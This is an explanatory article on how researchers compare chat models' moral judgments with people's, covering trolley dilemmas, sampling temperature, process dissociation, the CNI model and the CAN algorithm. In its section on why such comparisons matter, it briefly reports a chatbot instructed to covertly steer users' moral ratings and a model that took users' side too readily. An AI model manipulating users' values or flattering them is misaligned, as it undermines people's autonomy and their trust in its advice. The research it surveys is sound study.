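# How the moral judgments of language models compare with those of people on outcomes, norms and utilitarian tendency

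## Moral dilemmas, chat models and the idea of a shared scale

A sacrificial dilemma is a scenario in which harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. Psychologists have used such scenarios for more than two decades to study when people will tolerate the killing of one person to save several. More recently, researchers have put the same scenarios to chat models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared their answers with people's. Some researchers conclude that a model is "more utilitarian" than another model, or than people.

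A runaway trolley is heading toward five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Suppose a person answers that pushing would be wrong. When Madur (2026) put the case to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the model answered that pushing is permissible, because saving five lives produces more well-being than saving one, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. To call the model more utilitarian than the person, we need a scale that applies to both, and some reason to think that the footbridge answer shows where each falls on it.

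### The trolley cases and the two labels

In the switch case, a variant of the footbridge case, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. Both cases trade one life for five, but people judge them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, name two differences that matter psychologically. The death on the side track is a foreseen side effect of saving the five, while the death of the man on the footbridge is the means of saving them. Pushing the man also takes personal force, which pulling a lever does not. In the loop case, which falls between the two, the lever sends the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it before it can reach the five.

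Awad and colleagues gathered answers to all three dilemmas from 70,000 website visitors in 42 countries. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the order is better established than the percentages.

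The five models Madur tested in spring 2026 show the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 all accepted pulling the lever in the switch case. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen accepted it in the loop case, and only Gemini accepted the push. Five models are a very small group, and the two studies asked different questions. Awad and colleagues showed drawings and asked what a man in blue should do, while Madur's models had to judge the action permissible or not permissible. The difference matters because a person can think it permissible to pull a lever without thinking that anyone should.

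Psychologists classify the answers using two terms from moral philosophy. A utilitarian response is the one that produces the better total outcome, such as pulling the lever or pushing the man. A deontological response is the one that follows a moral norm, here the norm against killing, even when the outcome is worse. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of this research, uses the more guarded phrases "characteristically utilitarian" and "characteristically deontological". This caution is needed because the labels describe answers without specifying the motives behind them. Someone can choose to pull the lever without accepting utilitarianism, which is a far more demanding theory. It requires people to promote everyone's welfare impartially, with no special priority for themselves or their families, and on some views to give most of their income to needy strangers, as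 Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) point out in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*.

The models' explanations show the same gap. GPT-5.5 labeled its switch answer "utilitarian", but one reason it gave was that the worker's death is not a direct means of saving the others the way it is in other versions. That distinction wouldn't matter if only the number of lives counted. On the footbridge, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen all labeled their answers deontological, though all five models would have looked utilitarian from the switch case alone.

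### What a single yes-or-no score mixes together

The obvious way to score a respondent is to count their yes answers to a batch of such dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng describe two confounds in this count, each of which combines things that should be measured separately.

In these dilemmas, accepting the better outcome always means breaking the norm. Suppose, as a simplification, that a respondent says yes whenever the pull of the outcome, *o*, is larger than the pull of the norm, *n*. The number of yes answers then goes up if *o* rises or *n* falls, and nobody can tell from the count alone which has happened.

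Psychopathy is the standard example. People who score high on psychopathic traits tend to give more utilitarian responses to trolley-type dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng think this is more likely because such people care less about causing harm than because they care more about human welfare. Kahane and colleagues gave 194 American adults four up-close dilemmas, including the footbridge, followed by several questionnaires. Utilitarian responses correlated with psychopathic traits (.29) and with a more lenient view of ordinary wrongdoing in business, such as an executive padding an expense account (.25). That leniency would be surprising if utilitarian responses expressed a strong concern for the general good. Across their studies, the team found no link between utilitarian responses and impartial, altruistic concern for others.

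The link with psychopathy itself is small. A correlation of .29 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, and *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgment. Most people who would push the man are not psychopaths. The example needs only the weaker claim that some people answer yes because they object only weakly to harm, and that the score cannot distinguish them from others who answer yes. The score has the same limitation for models. If a new model accepts more sacrifices than the one before it, its training may have made its answers more responsive to the number of lives at stake or less responsive to the rule against killing, and a developer would have good reason to want to know which.

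The other confound concerns doing and not doing. In the trolley cases the better outcome requires an act, and the norm requires only that one keep still. A respondent who dislikes intervening in anything will therefore look like a firm believer in the norm against killing. Gawronski and Ng separate the two with a reversed footbridge case. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his body would stop it and save the five, but a bystander could grab his arm. Now the norm calls for action, and the better total outcome comes from doing nothing. Four simple tendencies give four patterns of answers:

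| What decides the answer | Push the man off the bridge? | Grab the falling man's arm? |
|---|---|---|
| The better total outcome | Yes | No |
| The moral norm | No | Yes |
| A preference for not acting | No | No |
| A preference for acting | Yes | Yes |

With the original question alone, the second and third rows look the same, and so do the first and fourth. Telling them apart requires both versions. The CNI model is based on this idea. It is a statistical model that uses answers to four versions of each dilemma to estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction.

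There is no settled measure of human moral judgment to compare a model with. Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *To kill or not to kill*, reviewed the instruments that psychologists use to study life-and-death moral decisions. They judged two of them psychometrically sound but too narrow to serve as a gold standard, and they found that the field had not agreed on what moral decision-making is.

### How a chat model produces an answer

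Chat models add difficulties because of how they work. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can therefore answer yes to a question one time and no the next.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the temperature *T* enters when the scores become probabilities:

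*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and that "yes" has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1. Its probability is about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60% at 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The same model can therefore look undecided or completely certain, depending on the temperature that the experimenter or provider has set. The model's percentage also counts repeated samples from a single program, whereas the 81% who would pull the lever in the website study are separate people.

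Researchers cannot always control a model's settings. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature zero but left Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' defaults, since Anthropic's interface for extended reasoning does not permit zero. This mattered less than it might have, because each model answered every question three times in each mode and its verdict varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. Some verdicts varied even at temperature zero, where in theory none should. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), researchers typed dilemmas from earlier human studies, word for word, into the public web pages of two chat models, so the provider's settings applied throughout.

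The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which almost certainly includes textbooks and blog posts about trolley problems. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to replicate the patterns of word use that recur most often. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further, on a much smaller body of examples and ratings, to behave like a good chat assistant.

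Fine-tuning can change a model's moral answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version tuned for chat leaned strongly toward inaction and toward answering "no", but the version with only pretraining did not. A chat model's moral profile therefore partly reflects what its developer and the people who rated its replies considered good behavior in a chatbot.

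The developer can also change the product after release, sometimes without notice. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether to pull the lever. On March 5, 2026, the model answered yes in 30% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, with the same wording, settings and dated version of the model, it answered yes in 14% of 100 requests. That drop is too large for chance to explain, even with the smaller second sample. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. The study was meant to repeat and extend an experiment from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, but could not repeat it exactly because OpenAI had withdrawn o1-mini, one of the two models they tested. A chat model's score should therefore be reported with the model's version and the test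 date.

### Why researchers make the comparison

People already ask chat models what they ought to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports such requests in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. The company sorted the requests into nine topics, including ethics, but three-quarters were about health, work, relationships or money. Moral questions come up within those other topics too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes long exchanges about spending, dating and careers in which users asked "am I doing the right thing" and adopted the model's moral verdict on their conduct. These exchanges bear little resemblance to the footbridge dilemma, which is a reason for caution in inferring how models give advice from their scores on trolley problems.

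*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) both report that chatbots can change people's moral views. In the second study, however, the chatbot had instructions to steer people's ratings without revealing the direction. Such deliberate steering differs from the influence of a model that merely leans one way. Maier, one of the researchers behind the Llama comparison, told Dolan that the effect of such leanings on users was still an open question.

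Some researchers propose another use for language models, as stand-ins for human participants in psychology experiments. This requires the models to give answers like people's, so a model that answers more sensibly than people do would be a bad substitute.

Developers want to know what values their models display because they can change them. Anthropic found that Claude took the user's side too readily in conversations about relationships, and trained its next models on invented scenarios of that kind. It then measured about half the earlier rate of this behavior in Claude Opus 4.7, but could not say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios. *The Morality of Probability*, a working paper by O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues listed by Microsoft Research, examines which moral values leading models favor in dilemmas. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its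 researcher May and co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in *Nature* that plausible answers don't prove moral competence, and that developers need such proof before anyone lets a model allocate organs for transplant.

A model that answers moral questions as people do does not necessarily answer them well. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them scored the model against a reference standard, often the judgments of crowd workers or experts. They object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer for the standard to contain. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, when 51% of respondents would push and 49% would not, a model that always says no agrees with about half of them, but this does not show which half has the better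 argument. Madur describes the aim of such work as reporting "what models do, not what is right". Even a descriptive comparison must specify which people the model is being compared with. In the website study, Americans accepted the sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan did, so a model that closely resembled one group would differ from the other.

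## How the CNI model separates consequences, norms and inaction

The reversed footbridge case can show that someone refuses to push the man because they are reluctant to act, not because of the norm against killing. But outcomes, norms and a reluctance to act each influence most people to some degree, so comparing people with chat models requires a number for each influence. Psychologists get these numbers by changing one feature of a dilemma at a time and measuring how much the answers change.

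### Process dissociation and what it leaves out

In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied process dissociation, a procedure from memory research, to moral dilemmas. It compares answers to two kinds of dilemma that each propose a harmful act. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with sacrificing one person to save five, and sacrificing one person for the health of another. In the first, the outcome favors the act but the norm forbids it, while in the second the outcome and the norm both count against it.

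Conway and Gawronski suppose that the outcome decides a respondent's answer with probability *U*, the utilitarian inclination. When the outcome does not decide, the respondent still rejects the harm with probability *D*, the deontological inclination. The probability of answering "unacceptable" is then:

- where the harm does not pay: *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- where the harm pays: (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives *U*. If a respondent answers "unacceptable" 90% of the time when the benefits do not outweigh the harm and 60% of the time when they do, then *U* = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and *D* = 0.60 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.86. A simple count of yes answers would show only that this person accepts the harm in 40% of the cases where the benefits outweigh it.

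*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to study 124 people who discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. The utilitarian chatbot raised people's *U* and left their *D* roughly unchanged, while the deontological chatbot raised *D* and left *U* roughly unchanged. Counting yes-or-no answers could have shown that the two groups diverged, but not that one had changed mainly in *U* and the other in *D*.

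However, as Gawronski and Ng point out, *D* still mixes respect for the norm with a general preference for inaction, because the norm forbids acting in both kinds of dilemma. The higher *D* that Lyu and colleagues measured could mean that the deontological chatbot made people respect norms more, or that it made them more reluctant to act in general.

### Four versions of one dilemma

Separating adherence to norms from a preference for inaction requires dilemmas in which a norm demands action. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced such dilemmas along with the CNI model. The paper uses six scenarios based on real events, each in four versions. One scenario comes from the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. His return home for treatment set off a public argument about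 the risk of an outbreak.

In the version for experiments, the respondent directs a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a rare and highly contagious virus. She also has an immune deficiency. The four versions differ in what the virus does to other people and in what the director could do about the student:

| The norm | Benefits of acting | Effect of the virus on others | Proposed action |
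|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Greater than costs | Kills old people and children | Give the student a drug that stops the spread but will kill her |
| Forbids acting | Smaller than costs | Causes stomach cramps | Give the student a drug that stops the spread but will kill her |
| Demands acting | Greater than costs | Causes stomach cramps | Send the student home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading the virus |
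| Demands acting | Smaller than costs | Kills old people and children | Send the student home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading the virus |

Only the top row has the structure of a trolley problem. The bottom row reverses the conflict, as in the case of the falling man. In the two middle rows, the norm and the outcome agree, so a respondent who cares about either has reason to refrain from giving the drug in one and to send the student home in the other.

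In the first of the original studies, 201 American online workers judged whether each action was acceptable. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) later published the rates for every dilemma in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. For the student with the virus, the rates were 29%, 24%, 52% and 40%, from the top row to the bottom. Greater benefits raised acceptance by about 8 percentage points on average, and switching from a norm that forbids the action to one that demands it raised acceptance by about 20. Some of the answers are odd. A quarter of the sample would accept killing the student to spare others stomach cramps, and nearly half would not accept sending her home to save her life when others risked nothing worse than those cramps. These answers play a large part in the dispute over the method.

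The original set has 24 dilemmas (six scenarios, each in four versions). Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski extended it to 48 in 2020. Gawronski and Ng searched the literature in May 2023 and collected 67 studies that had used the CNI model, with 16,532 participants in total.

### From four rates of acting to three scores

The equations combine three conditional probabilities. With probability *C*, the respondent answers according to the outcome, acting if the benefits exceed the costs. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *C*, the respondent follows the norm with probability *N*. A respondent who follows neither the outcome nor the norm refrains from acting with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. An *I* above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction, and an *I* below 0.5 means a general preference for action.

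In the top row of the dilemma, the norm forbids a beneficial act. A respondent can come to act in two ways. They may decide by the outcome, with probability *C*, or they may decide by neither outcome nor norm and happen to prefer action, with probability (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). When acting would do more harm than good, only the second way remains. When a norm demands the act, the respondent may also act by following the norm, with probability (1 − *C*)*N*. The table works through the four cases for two invented respondents, A with *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6, and B with *C* = 0.1, *N* = 0.2 and *I* = 0.53.

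| Version | Probability of acting | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, beneficial | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Forbidden, costly | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Demanded, beneficial | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Demanded, costly | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

A trolley-type study uses only the top row, where A and B are equally "utilitarian". Only the other three versions show that A is three times as sensitive to consequences as B and more than twice as sensitive to norms.

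The equations also show exactly what is wrong with process dissociation, which uses the two versions in which the norm forbids acting. If the CNI equations describe a respondent correctly, *U* equals *C*, but *D* equals *N* + (1 − *N*)*I*. Respondent A's *D* would be 0.8, the same as that of someone with no sensitivity to norms and an *I* of 0.8.

This may affect what psychologists conclude about moral reasoning. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies, several using process dissociation, with 4,204 participants. People who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reason, gave more utilitarian answers but were no less averse to harm. Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies and found that more reflective thinkers scored slightly higher on both *C* (a correlation of .08) and *N* (.12).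 The two methods give different results on whether reflection is related to sensitivity to norms, though correlations this small are weak evidence.

### Fitting the scores

Real answers never match the equations perfectly, so researchers estimate the scores by maximum likelihood. A program searches for the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that would make the observed answers most probable. If *k*ⱼ of the *n*ⱼ answers to version *j* favor acting, and the equations give acting a probability of *P*ⱼ, the program maximizes

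Σⱼ [*k*ⱼ ln *P*ⱼ + (*n*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ) ln(1 − *P*ⱼ)]

Most studies pool the answers of a whole group and estimate one set of scores for it. The quality of the fit is measurable with a statistic called *G*², which compares the observed number of answers of each kind, *O*, with the number that the fitted equations predict, *E*:

*G*² = 2 Σ *O* ln(*O* / *E*)

*G*² is zero when the predicted rates match the observed rates exactly. The equations use three unknown scores to fit four rates, which leaves one prediction to test. The prediction is that greater benefits raise the rate of acting by the same amount, *C*, whether the norm forbids the act or demands it. If the two increases were really equal, chance would make them differ enough to push *G*² above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

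The same statistic tests whether two groups differ. The researcher fits the model to both groups, first with separate parameters for each and then with, say, *N* forced to be equal. If *G*² rises by more than 3.84, the groups differ in *N*.

Lu and colleagues scored one set of answers in three ways, which shows what the procedure adds. They gave the 24 dilemmas to 89 young people in China whose questionnaire answers suggested Internet addiction, and to 38 whose answers did not. On the trolley-type dilemmas, the first group accepted an average of 3.24 of the six sacrifices and the second group 2.29, so the first group would count as more utilitarian under the usual analysis. Under process dissociation, the first group had a lower *D*, with no reliable difference in *U*. Under the CNI model, the groups differed in their response to norms. *N* was 0.20 in the first group and 0.36 in the second,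 and forcing the two to be equal raised *G*² by 17, compared with only 1.3 for *C* and 2.4 for *I*. The first group was therefore less responsive to norms, and there was no good evidence that it cared more about the outcome.

### What people score

Gawronski and colleagues list the scores from the original studies, each of which had between 184 and 201 American participants. Each comparison appears twice because the team ran every study twice:

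| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged whether the act is acceptable | 0.20 and 0.23 | 0.39 and 0.32 | 0.48 and 0.44 |
| Said whether they would do it | 0.25 and 0.22 | 0.33 and 0.23 | 0.61 and 0.58 |
| No demanding side task | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.25 and 0.28 | 0.47 and 0.46 |
| Demanding side task | 0.18 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.27 | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Low psychopathy | 0.25 and 0.27 | 0.25 and 0.36 | 0.57 and 0.59 |
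| High psychopathy | 0.20 and 0.13 | 0.12 and 0.00 | 0.53 and 0.53 |

The 95% confidence intervals mostly extend 0.03 to 0.05 on either side. Two further studies compared women and men, whose scores also differ somewhat.

Human sensitivity to consequences is low on this scale. A *C* of 0.2 means that reversing the balance of benefits and harms changes the rate of acting by 20 percentage points. A chat model with a *C* of 0.5, which looks like a middling score, would be far more responsive to outcomes than any group in the table.

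The wording of the question also affects the results. In both wording studies, people were more reluctant to act when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. The pooled evidence that Gawronski and Ng review confirms both this greater reluctance and a lower sensitivity to norms (*N*). Process dissociation would wrongly show the change as a rise in deontological inclination (*D*). In the first study, its formula gives a *D* of about 0.68 for judgments and 0.74 for decisions, even though sensitivity to norms fell. A fair comparison between a chat model and these samples therefore requires asking the model the same question that the people answered.

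The psychopathy rows show why some people readily accept sacrifices. Putting the scores from the second psychopathy study into the top-row equation gives a 54% rate of acting for the high-psychopathy group and 46% for the low-psychopathy group. The high-psychopathy group looks more utilitarian but is half as sensitive to consequences. It accepts more sacrifices because the norm has no measurable effect on its judgments. Across the studies that Gawronski and Ng pooled, psychopathy correlates at −.45 with *N*, −.16 with *I* and −.15 with *C*. Some individual studies found no link with *C*, so the safe conclusion is that psychopathy does not make people more sensitive to outcomes.

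A person's *C* and *N* scores are fairly stable over time, but their *I* score is much less so. When American online workers took the test twice, a month apart, the scores correlated at .81 for *C*, .84 for *N* and .41 for *I*. The correlation for *I* is lower partly because *I* depends on the answers left over after *C* and *N* have accounted for the rest. Estimates of *I* are much more precise for a whole group because they draw on more answers, as the narrow confidence intervals in the original studies indicate.

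### The CAN algorithm and very consistent respondents

Liu and Liao proposed a simpler scoring method, the CAN algorithm, which needs no fitting. Feng and Liu (2022), in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making*, and Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating the Multiple Psychological Processes in Everyday Moral Decision-Making*, both write such scores as plain differences and averages. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the rates of acting in the four versions, in the order of the tables above. Then:

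- consequences: *C* = [(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*p*₃ − *p*₄)] / 2
- action: *A* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄) / 4
- norms: *N* = [(*p*₃ − *p*₁) + (*p*₄ − *p*₂)] / 2

The CAN algorithm gives respondent A, with rates of 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49, a *C* of 0.30, an *N* of 0.35 and an *A* of 0.465. *C* is the same as in the CNI model, but *N* is lower because the CNI model divides the 0.35 by 1 − *C*, which gives 0.5. *N* in the CNI model is the norm's influence on the answers that the outcome has not already decided, whereas in the CAN algorithm it is the norm's influence on all answers. *A* is the overall rate of acting, so a high *A* indicates a tendency to act, while a high *I* indicates a tendency not to.

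The choice between the methods matters most for respondents who answer very consistently, which can include a chat model that gives the same answer every time. If a respondent always chooses the better outcome, *C* = 1 and every term containing *N* or *I* is multiplied by zero. The answers then contain no information about *N* or *I*, so the fitting program cannot estimate them. A similar problem arises if a respondent always follows the norm, because *I* drops out of the equations. The CAN algorithm handles both cases. It gives a respondent who always chooses the better outcome a *C* of 1, an *N* of 0 and an *A* of 0.5.

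A less single-minded respondent can also cause trouble, such as one who acts when the norm and the outcome both favor acting, refrains when both oppose it, and splits evenly when they conflict. This respondent's rates of action are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. Outcomes and norms seem to matter equally here, and the CAN algorithm gives 0.5 for each. The CNI equations, however, give a *C* of 0.5 and an *N* of 1, with *I* undefined. If the equations put the norm before the outcome, *C* would be 1 and *N* would be 0.5. The answers give no reason to prefer either order. The same problem arises for any respondent that never goes against both the norm and the outcome at once, and a capable chat model may well be one.

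The CNI scores also cannot fall below zero. If someone acts more often when the costs exceed the benefits, the fitted *C* stops at zero, while the CAN score turns negative. Feng and Liu rescored the answers of 634 Polish students to measure how much the scoring method matters for individuals. They left out 120 students because the program reported errors or the CNI equations fitted their 24 answers badly. For the rest, the average *C* was almost the same under both methods (0.25 with the CNI model and 0.24 with the CAN algorithm), but the average *N* was 0.31 with the CNI model and 0.20 with the CAN algorithm. Dividing 0.20 by 1 − *C* would raise it only to about 0.26, so part of the remaining gap probably comes from negative scores that the CNI model sets to zero.

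Feng and Liu call the higher figures overestimates. That is fair for scores cut off at zero, but dividing by 1 − *C* reflects a different definition, not an error. Gawronski and Ng point out that the CAN scores often correlate strongly with one another, so a real difference in one can produce a spurious difference in another unless the analysis controls for the overlap. When researchers control for it, the two methods usually lead to the same conclusions about groups of people.

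### The dispute over what the scores mean

Baron and Goodwin (2020) make the most sustained criticism of the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They object to treating a preference for inaction as separate from deontology. Most deontological rules prohibit actions, so a person who follows "first, do no harm" in every dilemma will look like someone who is simply reluctant to act. They argue that this reluctance helps explain why people reject utilitarian options, and that it should not count as a rival to the deontological explanation.

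Gawronski and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that a high *I* can express a deontological rule, and they admit that "sensitivity to moral norms" is a misleading name for *N* if it suggests that no norm lies behind *I*. They keep the two scores separate because the same change can move them in opposite directions, as happens when the question changes from "is it acceptable?" to "would you do it?" This is a good reason to measure both. But because a high *I* can express a deontological rule, it is not evidence that a respondent, human or machine, has no moral reason for holding back.

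Baron and Goodwin's worry about the strength of the norms is harder to answer. In the standard version of the transplant scenario, a surgeon could kill a patient to harvest organs, and in the reversed version, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The two versions differ in more than whether the norm forbids or demands an act, because the norm against killing is surely stronger than the norm of preventing someone else from killing, and stopping a colleague has side effects such as resentment and damage to lines of authority.

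A general preference for inaction can produce the same answers as a stronger response to norms that forbid action than to norms that demand it. Respondent A had a *C* of 0.3, an *N* of 0.5 and an *I* of 0.6. A respondent with the same *C* and no general preference for inaction (*I* = 0.5), but with norm scores of 0.6 for norms that forbid and 0.4 for norms that demand, would also act at rates of 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49. No statistical test can tell the two apart, because the answers can determine only three unknowns and separate norm scores would add a fourth.

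Gawronski and colleagues reply that the CNI model does allow for this asymmetry, since the difference shows up in *I*. That is correct as a description of behavior, but it means that an *I* above 0.5 may come from unequal norms rather than reluctance to act. In 2023, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tried to separate these explanations by letting participants skip dilemmas, which supplies extra information. They found unequal norms, but in the unexpected direction, since the norms that demand action had the stronger effect. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the answers, because 74% of the skips came from dilemmas in which norm and outcome conflict. They still regard the general concern as justified, and it applies equally to the CAN algorithm.

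The effect of benefits can also vary between versions. In the first original study, greater benefits raised acceptance of torture by 49 percentage points when a norm forbade it, but raised acceptance of the corresponding act by only 24 points when a norm demanded it. Averaging over several scenarios tends to even out such differences, so scores from only one or two scenarios are not very reliable.

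#### Whether respondents read the dilemmas as intended

The scoring depends on which outcome the researchers consider better and which norm they think applies. When Baron and Goodwin asked participants directly, many named rules that did not match the researchers' design. In one scenario, captors demand a ransom for a journalist and threaten to behead him. Under the design, the norm requires paying, even though the money will finance further killing. But plenty of people believe in a norm against paying ransoms.

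In reply, Gawronski and colleagues distinguish following a rule from conforming to it. A person can respond differently to causing harm and preventing harm without thinking of any rule, and *N* measures only the difference in response. They add that the CNI model fitted the answers in 21 of their 23 published studies and that *N* was above zero in every study, except in one subgroup selected for high psychopathy.

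The record of good fit is weaker support than it seems, because the fit test mainly checks whether benefits have the same effect under both kinds of norm. The equations could pass it even if participants ignored the norms completely. The consistently positive *N* is better evidence, because it shows that most people answer differently when the act prevents harm instead of causing it. When the criticism prompted a check of each scenario, five of the six generally behaved as intended, but in the ransom scenario the norm had no reliable effect in six of the eight original studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Gawronski and colleagues now advise leaving that scenario out, which reduces the extended set to 44 dilemmas.

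Dropping the ransom scenario changed only one of the 24 group comparisons in the original studies, and that one just missed significance. But it raised *N* by 0.02 to 0.09 in every group except the high-psychopathy group whose *N* stayed at zero. Scores from the full and reduced sets are therefore not interchangeable, so a fair comparison between a chat model and people has to use the same dilemmas for both.

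Baron and Goodwin call a response "perverse" when someone acts against both the norm and the better outcome, as in killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. In a 2021 rejoinder, they argue that the CNI method needs many such responses, and that these come from ambiguous scenarios. A trait such as psychopathy might then change how people interpret the scenarios rather than how sensitive they are to norms or outcomes. Gawronski and Ng object to the word "perverse" because calling an answer wrong doesn't explain it, but they agree that the CNI model cannot estimate *I* reliably without such answers.

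Such answers are common. Among Polish students who read the dilemmas in their own language, Feng and Liu found that 26% of answers favored acting when norm and outcome both opposed it, and 29% favored inaction when both supported acting. Both figures were higher among students who read in a foreign language (30% and 34%), which suggests that misunderstanding causes some of these answers. If so, part of the gap between a human *C* of 0.2 and a higher score for a chat model could reflect careful reading rather than different values.

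Researchers can check whether people read a scenario as intended before using it in a study. Xie and colleagues wrote 52 short scenarios about everyday conflicts between helping oneself and helping others, with four versions of each of 13 basic situations. They asked 209 people who would gain and who would lose from each act. In 14 of the scenarios, people did not agree with the intended reading reliably more often than they disagreed with it. The team kept only the six situations in which all four versions passed or nearly passed. Baron and Goodwin had asked for this kind of check on the CNI dilemmas.

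#### Whether the order of the scores matters

The CNI equations put consequences before norms. Baron and Goodwin argued that reversing the order could change the findings, and reported that a gender difference reversed in one analysis. Gawronski and colleagues replied that this analysis had used process dissociation, not the CNI model. When they reversed the order in the CNI model itself, statistical significance was unchanged in 21 of the 24 group comparisons from the original studies. The other three became significant, and none of the reliable differences changed direction.

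This is reassuring for comparisons between groups of people but less so for the scores themselves. In the first study, reversing the order raised the women's *C* from 0.22 to 0.29, lowered their *N* from 0.33 to 0.25 and left *I* unchanged, all from the same answers. The changes can be much larger for respondents who are more consistent than people, as with the evenly split respondent whose *N* is either 1 or 0.5. Gawronski and Ng recommend checking CNI results against the CAN algorithm, which puts neither consideration first.

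#### Evidence from outside the dilemmas

Gawronski and Ng report some evidence that the scores respond selectively to changes in the dilemmas and predict other answers people give, which they should not do if they were merely products of confusing scenarios. In four British experiments, saying that an outcome "might" happen instead of that it "will" happen lowered *C* but had no reliable effect on *N* or *I*, as expected if *C* measures sensitivity to outcomes. In a Polish sample of 702 people, *C* predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to the footbridge case, and the reverse was true of *N*. This fits the idea that the footbridge case engages the norm against killing more strongly.

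The same review describes a test of actual behavior. American participants predicted 70 simulated coin flips and reported their own successes, so they could lie to improve their results. In one study the best performers could win $50, and in another each reported success earned 10 cents for charity. People with a higher *N* cheated less in both. People with a higher *C* did not cheat more for charity, although a person who cared only about good outcomes would have had a reason to. *N* therefore appears to measure something that also affects behavior outside life-and-death stories, at least in people, but there is less evidence that *C* does.

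## Getting scorable answers from a chat model

The CNI model and the CAN algorithm both use how often respondents choose to act, so researchers must first turn replies into counts. This is easy with people, who tick one of a set of boxes. A chat model returns text, which depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's settings, and a published score does not show either.

### One dilemma from questionnaire to data point

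Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 302 short dilemmas to 22 models in November 2025 and gave 20 of them to 132 people. In one dilemma, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The possible actions are "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader."

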